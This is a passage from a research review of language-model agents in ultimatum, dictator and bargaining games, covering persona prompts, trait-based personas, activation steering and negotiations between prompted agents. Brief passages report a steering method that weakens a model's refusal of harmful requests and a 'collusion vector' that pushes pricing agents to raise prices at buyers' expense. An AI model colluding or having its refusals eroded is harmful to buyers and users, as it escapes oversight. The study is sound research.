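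The difference between the roles was extreme in proprietary models. In a smaller test with 200 decisions per model and role, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always proposed the even split at levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 to 5. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted the 8 euros every time, whatever its personality. An owner who tested GPT-5.1 only as a proposer would miss that the fairness prompt had no effect on its decisions as a responder.

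### Personas built from measured traits

*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) gave the model real people's scores on economic traits. The scores came from a survey of 1,000 Americans that measured 21 traits, including altruism, trust, patience, risk aversion and willingness to punish others. Each person was the basis for one agent. The prompt listed the person's scores as numbers with an average of zero, such as 0.82 for antisocial punishment, along with their age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test. The agent then played as someone with that personality.

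Kitadai and colleagues call this bias adjustment because they want the scores to offset the models' own tendencies without changing the models themselves. Three models divided 100 coins worth 10 cents each, using personas with all 21 traits, personas with six traits that represented the main patterns in the survey, or no persona. The instructions didn't tell the agents to maximise their profit because the group had found earlier that leaving this out made the results more like those of humans.

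Without a persona, GPT-4o mostly offered about 40 coins, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually offered 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always offered 40. With personas based on the traits of survey respondents, GPT-4o's most common offer rose to 50, Claude's offers spread out below 50, and Gemini's clustered tightly at 50. The traits did not make every agent more generous. There was no reason to expect them to, since they described the whole range of people in the survey.

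Adding persona traits changed the responders' behavior more than the proposers'. Without a persona, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins. With the traits, they accepted unfair offers less often, and their acceptance rate rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people.

Kitadai and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how closely the models matched data from classroom experiments. This distance reflects how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into another, so a lower number means a closer match. The table gives the distances in hundredths and includes the better of the two trait prompts for each model.

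| Model | Offers, no persona | Offers, best trait prompt | Responses, no persona | Responses, best trait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.289 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.08 | 0.332 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.227 | 0.082 |

The distance fell by between 14 and 33 percent for offers and by between 58 and 69 percent for responses. Kitadai and colleagues explain that responders judge a fixed offer, and this judgment depends directly on traits such as the dislike of having less, while proposers also have to predict another player's reaction. However, Gemini matched people better with six traits than with 21, perhaps because it followed the longer list too literally and rejected too many offers.

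Some of the improvement may have come from variety alone. Kitadai and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and gave 1,000 proposers without a persona the same prompt, so their answers would be expected to differ little. Adding 1,000 different lists of numbers would spread out the answers even if the models misinterpreted every trait. Shuffling the scores among the agents would be a useful control, because an unchanged fit would mean that the models were not using the combinations of traits found in real people. Kitadai and colleagues also could not check whether any agent chose as its human counterpart would, because the survey and the classroom experiments involved different people.

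These results seem to contradict those of Ferraz and colleagues, whose responders were less sensitive to prompts than their proposers. The two experiments used different models, but their prompts also described the players differently. Kitadai and colleagues' prompts included scores for punishing others, and the 21-trait version also included the dislike of having less, both of which bear directly on whether to refuse an offer. In both experiments, then, responders were more sensitive to prompts about refusal or its motives than to a general description of a fair character.

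### A fairness prompt on one side only

A fairness prompt that works in both roles raises both the proposer's offer and the responder's threshold. Rejections should become rarer if only the proposer has the prompt, and may become more common if only the responder has it. For example, DeepSeek's average offer of 33 percent is well above its average threshold of 16.5 percent. If a prompt raised the responder's threshold to 40 percent and the proposer still offered 33 percent, the responder would reject an offer it would otherwise have accepted.

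Ferraz and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose all responders accept even splits. A level-5 proposer makes the low offer 83 percent of the time and a level-1 responder refuses it 31 percent of the time, so neither player gets anything in about 26 percent of their games. If the responder is at level 3 instead, this happens in only about 7 percent of games. If both players are at level 1, it happens in fewer than 3 percent, because the proposer rarely makes the low offer. The calculation ignores the large differences between models, but it shows that how often a fair responder's refusals leave both players with nothing can depend heavily on the proposer.

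The proposer could avoid most of these failures by learning about the responder's prompt before making an offer. That knowledge is also how the prompt benefits the responder's owner, since refusing the only offer earns nothing. In Yadav and colleagues' five-round games, the proposer can also learn the threshold during play.

*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites evidence that human responders are more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made as proposers. It explains this with universalisation, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone acted that way. In the paper's model, a player who gives this enough weight never makes an offer that she would reject.

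Prompted agents can pass this test and still accept divisions that they would not propose. Level-1 agents proposed the even split 91 percent of the time, yet 69 percent of them accepted 8 euros out of 40. Accepting low offers keeps deals from failing, but it also lets a selfish proposer keep 80 percent of the money without much risk. Whether an owner wants a firmer responder depends on whether proposers will find out that it is firm.

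### Remembered games and altered rules

The ultimatum game appears in thousands of papers and textbooks, so a model in any of these experiments may recognise the game and reproduce a well-known answer instead of weighing the payoffs. Economists teach both that a selfish responder accepts any positive amount and that people reject low offers, so the model could reproduce either answer.

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) used their testing platform, NegotiationArena, to give GPT-4 every possible offer from 0 to 10 units, 20 times each. In the standard game, GPT-4 accepted nearly every positive offer, as textbook game theory recommends. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name.

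Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn to the game, so that player 1 made an offer, player 2 could reply with a counteroffer, and player 1 made the final decision. Player 1 then faces the same choice as the responder in the standard game, which is to accept the offer or get nothing. But GPT-4 no longer accepted every positive offer, and it refused more often when it was offered less. They conclude that GPT-4 had learned the rational action for the standard game but could not fully apply it to a new one.

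Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the extra turn did more than make the game less familiar. Player 1 started with all the money and had already proposed a division, so a low counteroffer could look like an attempt to take something from its owner, which people might also resist. The experiment shows that GPT-4's textbook play was fragile, but not that GPT-4 had memorised the standard answer. The result also concerns a model from late 2023.

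Araujo and Uhlig considered whether their models copied published results and concluded from the written explanations that this played little or no role. The offers above half support this conclusion, because human results do not usually include such offers. The explanations are less convincing, since a model can reproduce a familiar pattern without mentioning its source. In one of Polachek and colleagues' games, however, DeepSeek-R1 did mention studies in which people reject low offers, and it considered the 30 to 40 percent that it described as the typical offer.

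A model's familiarity with the game could also affect tests of mood and personality. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness and disgust in models and measured how often they rejected unfair offers. The paper suggests that the results may be consistent because the game's known emotional effects are well represented in training data. A model given a fairness persona could behave consistently for the same reason, since descriptions of fair-minded people refusing 2 dollars out of 10 are easy to find.

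The most direct way to separate memory from calculation is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this by paying the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder who only wants points should now refuse anything below 40. If the sum is 100 points, three kinds of responder would give different answers:

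| Offer | Follows the textbook rule | Copies typical human play | Calculates the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Accepts | Usually refuses | Refuses |
| 37 points | Accepts | Usually accepts | Refuses |
| 50 points | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The offer of 37 is the most informative, because refusing it makes sense only under the new rules. But a model that also plays the proposer might never make such an offer, so the experimenters show responders a fixed series of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, playing 20 games per offer, under both the original and the altered payoffs. Another version keeps the structure of the game but changes its description and numbers.

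*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how a task's description affects a language model's choices in the ultimatum game and six other tasks. The experimenters write several descriptions of the same game without changing the payoffs. They fit a statistical model to the language model's choices under one description and then use it to predict choices under another. If the prediction fails, the language model is responding to something in the description other than the payoffs.

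Fairness prompts should also be tested with the game reworded. Suppose a responder with a fairness prompt refuses 20 dollars out of 100 when the instructions name the ultimatum game. An experimenter could rewrite the game as a dispute over dividing the proceeds from a jointly owned car, with a final offer and no mention of proposers or responders. If the agent then accepts 20 dollars, its refusal depended on recognising the game, and the prompt may do little in a real negotiation.

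## Changing social preferences inside the model

Prompt experiments show that a word such as "selfish" changes how a model divides money, but they don't show what the word changes inside the model. In an open-weight model, researchers can read and edit the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt, so they can look for that internal change and then try to produce it without the word.

### Activations, features, probes and steering vectors

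A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then revises each list in a series of layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the final list determines how likely each possible next token is. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses the same numbers to represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. These patterns are called features, and people can often name what a feature responds to. One feature in Llama, for example, makes the tokens "split" and "50" more likely.

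A probe is a simpler method. Researchers collect a model's activations in two kinds of case, such as offers it accepted and offers it refused, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that distinguishes the two kinds.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 1) after a generous prompt and (1, 2) after a selfish one. The difference, (2, −1), can serve as a steering vector. Researchers multiply the vector by a number that sets how strongly they steer the model. If a prompt without a persona produces (2, 2), adding half the vector gives (3, 1.5) and subtracting half gives (1, 2.5).

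### What one word changes

Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to divide 100 dollars and told it that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The prompts were otherwise identical. The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent when called generous, 22.1 percent when called selfish and 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither adjective. These averages come from the probabilities of the model's most likely answers, so random sampling doesn't affect them.

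The "generous" prompt raised giving by less than 3 points, while the "selfish" prompt lowered it by 24. The two prompts therefore mostly contrast an ordinary even split with selfishness, and the internal difference between them may have more to do with splitting evenly than with self-sacrifice.

To find that difference, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer, and subtracted those for the selfish prompt from those for the generous one. They scored each feature by how far this difference pointed in the feature's direction. A quirk of wording could also produce a high score, so they repeated the comparison with eight more pairs of prompts. Some changed the sum, and others used "prosocial" and "egoistic" or described the transfer differently. They kept only features that scored highly in all nine pairs and always changed in the same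 direction. They took the top 2,048 of these, about one in 4,000 of all the features in the dictionary. Most were in the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues then checked which other tasks activated these features. Of the 2,048 features, 328 were relatively more active on problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic, and 327 on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. The remaining 1,393 fitted neither group. The features that promote words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly in the multi-step group, which they take as a hint that fairness depends more on deliberation than on automatic responses.

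That reading is speculative. The answer to the game is a number, so features active in arithmetic may matter because they help the model choose one. The reading also fits poorly with Li and Shirado's finding that models give less when they reason first.

### From association to cause

Because a feature could differ between the two prompts without affecting the answer, Zhang and colleagues tested the selected features with activation patching. They ran the selfish prompt but overwrote these features with their values from the generous prompt, and then did the reverse. In both cases, giving moved towards its level under the other prompt.

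Under the generous prompt, overwriting the 328 multi-step features lowered giving by 10.3 points. Overwriting the 327 quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and overwriting a similar-sized random set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. Giving differed by 27 points between the two prompts, so the multi-step features alone account for more than a third of the gap. Features linked to strategy had a substantial effect while those linked to sentiment had little, so the persona word doesn't seem to work mainly by changing the emotional tone.

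Patching needs a second prompt to copy from. To make a more portable tool, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 classified features into a steering vector, weighting each by how much it differed between the "selfish" and "generous" prompts. They added this vector to the activations under the neutral prompt, with a dose of 1 adding the full difference in those features. As the dose rose from −3 to 3, the model's answers moved steadily from giving nothing towards an even split, a gradual adjustment that a persona adjective doesn't allow.

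### The same vector in other games

The vector came from the dictator game but also changed the model's behavior in other games. In a trust game, an investor can send money to a second player, who receives three times the amount and may return some. The model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent at a dose of 1 and 2.8 percent at a dose of −1. In a public goods game, where four players can pay into a pot that benefits everyone, contributions also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

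In the ultimatum game, the generous direction raised both the proposer's offers and the responder's minimum acceptable offer. A selfless responder would lower that minimum, since a refusal also costs the proposer money. The higher minimum looks like inequity aversion or an even-split norm, which fits the small effect of the word "generous" in the original prompts.

The vector might instead just push the model towards larger numbers, because in all these games the model answers with a number, and a higher number counts as more generous or more fair. As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, including one about the price of a bat and a ball, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and a modest push might not change an answer to which the model already assigned a high probability. Positive steering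 moved dictators towards half rather than towards 100, which counts against this explanation. A more direct check would be to ask how much the dictator keeps, because a vector that increases generosity should then lower the number.

### Altruism that accepts less

Fan, Murugan and colleagues, in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, define altruism in the ultimatum game the opposite way, as accepting an offer rather than refusing it. Their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, responded to offers from a total of 100 play-money tokens. They ran 40 agents in each condition and measured the offer size at which half of them accepted.

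| Method | What the experimenters varied | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Nothing | 30 |
| Persona prompt | Added an altruistic, fairness-minded persona | 10 |
| Six worked examples with reasoning | Share of examples that accept, from none to all | 40 down to 10 |
| Probe steering | Dose | 60 down to 30 |

The altruistic part of the persona evidently outweighed the fairness-minded part. The persona prompt moved the threshold a long way but gave no control over how far, whereas worked examples gave graded control. Fan and colleagues conclude that strong prompting is competitive with steering in this game.

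Steering had a clearer advantage in a lottery task. Giving the model a persona that was "barely" inclined to take risks did not change its choices, but with a "slightly" inclined persona it gambled on very poor odds. Raising the activity of two risk-related features changed its choices more smoothly. Asking the model to reason before it answered made it more cautious.

The experiment also suggests that prompting and steering can produce similar behaviour in different ways. For the ultimatum game, Fan and colleagues raised the activation of a single feature labelled as altruistic and selfless behaviour, and it became the most active feature in the model. With the persona prompt, the most active features were much the same as without a persona, and included ones for game theory and for offers and counteroffers. A persona prompt therefore does not necessarily change which features are most active.

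It is less clear that the probe measures altruism. Fan and colleagues trained it on the unsteered model's own decisions, labelling accepted offers as high altruism and refused ones as low. But the model mostly accepted large offers and refused small ones, so the probe may have learned to detect good offers. Steering with it would still move the threshold, as it did in both the Llama model and the smaller Qwen-2-7B, but might not make a proposer more generous.

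### Generous words and generous choices

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector from 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues, rather than from a game. They had Qwen 2.5-7B answer the dilemmas under instructions either to put others first or to protect its own interests. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two sets of answers.

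Without steering, this model gave 15 dollars out of 100 in the dictator game. At a dose of 3, it gave 55. The vector from the Llama experiment moved giving towards half, while this one moved it past half, perhaps because it came from instructions to make personal sacrifices. An owner may therefore need one vector for even splits and another for a generous agent.

Steering away from altruism worked poorly. Doses down to −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger negative doses raised its dictator gifts and ultimatum offers again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model. The low starting point also left little room for a decrease. Steering toward selfishness worked well in Llama-3.1-8B, which started near an even split. Since two models of similar size can respond so differently, much larger models may not work the same way.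 Outside researchers can't easily check this in proprietary models, because steering requires access to the activations.

The model's language sometimes changed more than its choices. In one game, the model could compensate another player whom it had previously cost 100 dollars. As the steering dose rose from 0 to 5, another model's ratings of how altruistic the answers sounded tripled, but the payment rose by only half. In some games, a vector for forgiveness had the opposite of its intended effect. After a betrayal in the trust game, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent less money, so an evaluator who read only the explanations would have judged it more forgiving. Strong doses also made the answers less coherent, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese, so Sun and Zhang concentrate on doses between −3 and 3.

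Sun and Zhang's most relevant result for fairness norms is about what the model expects from other players. They built a separate expectation vector from answers that predicted altruism or selfishness in other people, and asked the model to predict what the other player would give. This vector changed the predictions more than the altruism vector did, which suggests that the model represents its own generosity partly separately from that of other players. Steering might therefore set the model's expectation about the other player, which persona adjectives leave out, but Sun and Zhang did not test whether changing this expectation alters the model's own offers.

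### Is steering better than a sentence?

Wang and colleagues directly compared steering with the persona adjectives and decision rules described earlier. Llama 3 8B played each of 240 dictator games five times, choosing between two divisions each time. Most steering methods add the same vector to every input. IDEEA, which Wang and colleagues propose, clusters the activations for each trait and picks the direction that best suits the current input. Higher scores in the table mean that the model's choices matched the trait more closely. "Fixed steering" is the older method with the largest average gain.

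| Trait | Nothing added | Persona adjective | Decision rule | Fixed steering | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Total payoff | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Self-interest | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Competitiveness | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 292 percent for IDEEA and 272 percent for the persona adjectives. Those percentages depend heavily on equality and total payoff, where the model started close to zero. The average scores are 0.55 and 0.53, so the two methods are nearly tied. Steering may also have had an advantage, because the experiment had no separate set of games for choosing its settings.

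For someone who wants equal payoffs, stating the rule works much better than either, partly because it almost gives away the answer. But on self-interest, another fixed-vector method scored 0.88, compared with 0.68 for stating the rule.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steer models by training small additions to their attention weights, so the effect varies with the text. They steered six open models towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, and checked whether dictators' gifts, proposers' offers and responders' acceptance rates moved in the same direction as in people. Each of the 15 combinations of emotion and measure scored two points for a match and one for an ambiguous result.

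The models scored between 15 and 22 out of 30, and five of the six beat an earlier method of inducing emotions. But a model whose behaviour moved up or down at random would average 15. Four of the six scored 17 or less, so only the scores of 20 and 22 suggest much resemblance to people. The test also ignores the size of each change, and emotions are only indirectly related to fairness, so the results are weak evidence that steering reproduces human social preferences. Jafari and colleagues also found that their method can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which an owner would need to check for before using the method in a bargaining agent.

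### When steered agents interact

These experiments show that changing a model's activations can change how it divides money, often gradually. Because the models made their decisions alone, we can't conclude that steered agents reach agreement more often. Like a fairness prompt given to both players, the vector from Zhang and colleagues would raise both the offer and the minimum acceptable offer, so the agreement rate could rise or fall. Moving responders in the direction that Fan and colleagues call altruistic should reduce rejections.

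Steering can affect the outcome when two agents interact in a market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents set prices and one or both were steered with a collusion vector. On two of three price scales, average prices rose with steering strength, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 when one agent was steered and 0.89 and 0.95 when both were. On the third scale, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. However, colluding sellers can both earn more at the buyers' expense, whereas two players dividing a fixed sum can't both get a larger share.

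Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, come closer to bargaining. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards counteroffers and politeness in conversations between buyers and sellers. The gain in one kind of politeness was about 20 times larger over several turns than in a single reply, so a small effect in a one-shot test may grow as agents talk. Chebrolu and colleagues also measured the agreement rate, but they steered only Llama and not its partner, Mistral-7B. To learn whether a shared norm helps agents agree, an experimenter would have to steer both towards the same division and compare their agreement rate with that of an unsteered pair.

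## Games between two prompted agents

Whether a fairness prompt helps two agents agree depends on both players' instructions. In the most direct test so far, Yadav and colleagues gave both players a character and let them bargain. Two fair agents agreed in every game. Two greedy agents agreed in 94 percent of games but took much longer. The experiment did not include a pair without assigned characters.

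### How the experiment worked

Yadav and colleagues prompted each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, which makes nine pairings of proposer and responder. They ran every pairing on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The same model played both roles in each game.

They also varied how the agents reasoned before each move. Some answered directly, some thought step by step, and others first described their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Psychologists call this last kind of reasoning theory of mind. They ran ten games for each combination of pairing, model and reasoning method, for a total of 2,700.

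Every offer took the form "I get $X and you get $Y". Both agents could see the earlier offers and answers, but not each other's character or private reasoning.

In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues corrected an error in their analysis of strategies. The conference version had reported that greedy proposers behaved more like humans when they abandoned greedy strategies. That calculation included combinations of character and strategy that never occurred, since no greedy agent had labelled its opening offer as generous. In the corrected analysis, agents almost always chose strategies that fitted their characters. The correction did not change the agreement rates.

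### Agreement in the nine pairings

Each row of the table averages 300 games across all models and reasoning methods. Failed games count as five rounds and zero earnings, but the division column excludes them. Shares and earnings list the proposer first.

| Proposer | Responder | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Division when they agreed | Average earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | 100% | 1.1 | 50–50 | $5.03 and $4.97 |
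| Greedy | Selfless | 96% | 3.2 | 62–38 | $5.96 and $3.61 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 94% | 3.8 | 59–41 | $5.54 and $3.86 |
| Greedy | Fair | 90% | 4.0 | 56–44 | $5.01 and $3.99 |
| Fair | Selfless | 89% | 1.8 | 50–50 | $4.43 and $4.47 |
| Selfless | Selfless | 88% | 2.2 | 25–75 | $2.15 and $6.60 |
| Selfless | Greedy | 87% | 2.1 | 18–82 | $1.58 and $7.17 |
| Selfless | Fair | 83% | 2.5 | 30–70 | $2.51 and $5.83 |
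| Fair | Greedy | 81% | 3.0 | 46–54 | $3.70 and $4.40 |

Fair pairs almost always settled in the first round. The clearest exception was GPT-4o mini without added reasoning, which averaged 2.2 rounds but still agreed every time.

Pairing a fair agent with a different kind of agent did not reliably raise the agreement rate. Pairs with a fair proposer and a greedy responder had the lowest rate, 13 percentage points below pairs of greedy agents. The fair proposer opened by offering half, and the greedy responder often held out for more.

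Two selfless agents can fail to agree because neither will take the larger share, but this happened mostly with one model. Selfless pairs run by Llama 3.3 70B agreed in 24 of 50 games, while pairs run by the other five models agreed in 96 percent of theirs. When the Llama agents answered directly, selfless responders also reached no agreement with fair proposers in any of ten games. The opening offer in those games was almost certainly an even split, because the same proposer offered an even split to a fair responder and could not tell which type of responder it faced.

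The reasoning method also affected how often agents reached a deal. Across all nine pairings, they agreed in 80 percent of games when they answered directly, 90 to 92 percent when they used one of the three theory-of-mind methods, and 96 percent when they reasoned step by step. Agreement rose most between fair proposers and greedy responders, from 60 to 98 percent. At least with these models, prompting agents to think before answering may therefore prevent more failed deals than changing their character.

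### Agreements by mistake

Some of the agents that answered directly seem to have misunderstood the offers. Greedy responders run by Llama 3.3 70B accepted 1 dollar out of 10 in the first round of all ten games against greedy proposers, but they refused every offer in all ten games against selfless proposers. Those selfless proposers almost certainly opened by offering all 10 dollars, since they did so in every game against selfless responders.

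A responder prompted to be greedy should accept generous offers and reject low ones, but the model did the opposite, perhaps because it took the "I" in "I get $9 and you get $1" to mean itself. When the same model reasoned step by step, greedy responders immediately accepted offers of the full $10 and held out for almost half against greedy proposers.

A newer model, GPT-5.4 nano, seems to have made a similar mistake. In three of ten games without added reasoning, a supposedly selfless proposer kept everything and a greedy responder accepted the offer of nothing. In the other seven, the responder refused offers that were nearly always at least 6 dollars. Proposers could also make mistakes, as in a Llama 3.1 8B transcript where a selfless proposer reasoned that it should split the money evenly, then offered to keep 8 dollars and give 2.

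The agreement rate counts a deal like this as a success even though neither agent followed its character. Ma kept only the dictator trials in which the model had calculated both payoffs correctly, and the same check would be useful in these games. Without it, an experimenter may mistake a model's misreading of an offer for generosity or stubbornness.

### Opening offers and settlements in newer models

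Yadav and colleagues' revision also includes a smaller check on four newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.2. The check covers greedy and selfless proposers, who either answered directly or described both players' states of mind. Each combination again had ten games. The table gives the agreement rate and the average division for agents that answered directly.

| Model | Greedy with greedy | Greedy with fair | Selfless with selfless |
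|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100%, 50–50 | 100%, 50–50 | 50%, 54–46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 47–53 | 100%, 50–50 | 80%, 16–84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100%, 50–50 | 100%, 50–50 | 100%, 0–100 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 80%, 83–17 | 100%, 74–26 | 50%, 18–82 |

By Yadav and colleagues' measure of opening offers, greedy proposers in both models began by asking to keep at least 7 dollars, then gave way. Yadav and colleagues take the even divisions as evidence that greedy agents did not fully act out their character. They write that GPT-5.2's greedy proposers did not consistently propose to keep at least 70 percent and that Claude's proposed 50–50, but those figures describe the final settlements.

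Claude's games show how this probably happened. Selfless responders accepted 1 dollar from its greedy proposers in the first round, so that was the opening offer. Against greedy or fair responders, the rejected offers averaged 2.50 dollars and the final offer was 5. That fits a proposer who offered 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars in turn, then 5 in the fifth and last round.

If so, the even split may depend partly on the number of rounds. A proposer who raised her offer a dollar at a time would have reached only 3 dollars in a three-round game. Alternatively, she might have planned her concessions to reach half in the last round, however many rounds there were. Varying the number of rounds could distinguish these explanations, but Yadav and colleagues always used five.

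Selfless agents also changed course near the deadline. When two selfless Claude agents answered directly, the proposer offered all 10 dollars each round, and the responder refused four times before accepting in round five. Claude's fair responders did much the same with selfless proposers. They repeatedly refused all 10 dollars, presumably because that division was unequal, and then accepted it, ending with a less equal division than a greedy partner would have given them.

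Gemini's selfless pairs failed to agree in half their games, even though the refused offers averaged more than 9 dollars. When the agents first described both players' states of mind, they agreed every time and split the money evenly on average. This suggests that these agents could agree under the selfless prompt, but needed to consider the other player's position to do so reliably.

The check did not include fair proposers, so it doesn't show whether fair pairs in newer models still agree at once. In the check, three of the four models could reach an even split despite greedy instructions, given enough time.

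### What waiting would have cost

Waiting was free in Yadav and colleagues' game, but in a real negotiation delay can cost money, for example when goods lose value. Suppose the sum shrinks by 10 percent after each rejected offer. By the fifth round it has shrunk four times:

10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 dollars

Two greedy Claude agents that evenly split the money remaining in round five would get 3.28 dollars each, while two fair agents that agreed at once would get 5 dollars each. A greedy proposer that settled in round five would have to keep more than 76 percent of the remaining money to do better than an immediate even split. In round two it would need only 56 percent, so it can still gain from a short delay.

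We can apply the same delay cost to the original 2,700 games by using the average round of agreement in each group of ten. Without a delay cost, fair pairs earned 10 dollars between them and greedy pairs earned 9.40, counting failed games as zero. With the cost, fair pairs would have earned about 9.90 and greedy pairs about 7.20. The advantage of the fair pairs would have grown from 60 cents to about 2.70 dollars. Most of that advantage would have come from quicker agreement rather than fewer failures.

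This estimate assumes the agents would have made the same moves if they had known that delay reduced their payoffs. Greedy agents might have settled sooner. But agents don't always respond well to this penalty. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, yet accounting for delay lowered the share of possible gains they achieved from 95.4 to 66.2 percent.

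### What a fair agent loses to a greedy one

A fair responder earned 3.99 dollars on average against a greedy proposer, about a dollar less than against a fair one. Fair was still the best of the three prompts for a responder facing a greedy proposer, since a greedy responder earned 3.86 dollars and a selfless one earned 3.61.

Proposers gained almost nothing by being greedy in these games. Against fair responders, greedy proposers earned $5.01 and fair proposers $5.03, because the greedy proposers' larger shares only made up for their failed deals. If delay had cost 10 percent per round, greedy proposers would have earned about $3.70 and fair ones $4.99.

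A fair proposer is more vulnerable to a greedy responder than a greedy proposer is. Against a greedy responder, the fair proposer earned $3.70 and the greedy proposer earned $5.54. The fair proposer's $3.70 was $1.33 less than it earned against a fair responder. About 46 cents of that loss came from accepting a smaller share, and the other 87 cents from failed deals.

The greedy responder often lowered its own earnings as well. It took 54 percent of the money when a deal went through, but it lost so many deals that it earned $4.40 on average, compared with $4.97 for a fair responder facing the same proposer.

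However, better reasoning made exploitation more profitable. When the agents reasoned step by step, 98 percent of these games ended in agreement, and the greedy responder earned 5.15 dollars on average, compared with 4.89 for a fair responder that reasoned the same way. GPT-4o was the most consistent in giving money away. With any of the four reasoning methods, its fair proposers always reached a deal with greedy responders but kept only 4.11 dollars on average. Fair proposers run by o3-mini and DeepSeek stayed close to half.

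The fair proposer is weak partly because it starts at an even split, so any concession leaves it with less than half, whereas a greedy proposer can make several concessions before reaching an even split. Its prompt also doesn't tell it what to do when a responder refuses a fair offer. An owner could add an instruction to repeat the even split until the deadline, since a responder who cared only about money should accept 5 dollars in the last round. This would cause more delay, and more failed negotiations with responders who refuse anyway.

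### Does the fair prompt cause the agreement?

When both agents were given the fairness prompt, they agreed in all 300 games, but that prompt all but told them to split evenly. The result shows that the models could follow a shared rule that specified a division, not that they would have reached the same division if told only to "be fair".

Every agent's prompt defined all three characters before assigning one, so greedy agents also read that fair people share equally. This may have helped them settle on half after their first offers failed. But they might have done so anyway, because models learn from a lot of text in which people split money evenly. Removing the unused definitions from each prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

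A more serious problem is that Yadav and colleagues didn't test a pair of agents without assigned characters. Their baseline removed the added reasoning but kept the characters. Without a persona, GPT-4o almost always split the money evenly in Li and Shirado's dictator games, so two such agents might well have agreed at once in this game. In that case, the fair prompt would have changed the model's default behaviour very little, and the comparison between fair and greedy pairs may mainly measure the harm done by the greedy prompt.

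The samples are also small, with only ten of the 2,700 games for each combination of model, pairing and reasoning method. Even if all ten games end in agreement, the true failure rate could still be about one in four. The 300 fair games together make such a high rate unlikely overall, but they can't rule it out for a particular model.

Yadav and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the exact wording of the prompts. They had another model rewrite the prompts for GPT-4o's games with greedy proposers. The average agreement rate changed by no more than two percentage points, and the average game length changed by less than one round. They didn't repeat this check with fair proposers, where a looser description of fairness might have mattered more because it could have left out the even split.

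To isolate the effect of the prompt, an experiment would need to compare pairs of agents prompted to be fair, pairs given no character, and mixed pairs in the same game. Ideally, all the agents would have the same goal of earning money, and delay would reduce their earnings. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with a fairness prompt.

### Pairings based on personality

In an earlier study, *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) paired agents by personality instead of by attitude to fairness. They wrote ten prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, each describing a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Every personality played every other one and a copy of itself. The agents took turns making offers for up to six rounds and got nothing if they failed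 to agree.

When the agents divided 100 dollars, they agreed in 64.3 percent of 1,000 games. Agents low in agreeableness often failed to reach a deal, and never reached one with copies of themselves, but they did well when they succeeded. Against highly agreeable agents, they took 67 dollars on average when they moved first and 59 when they moved second.

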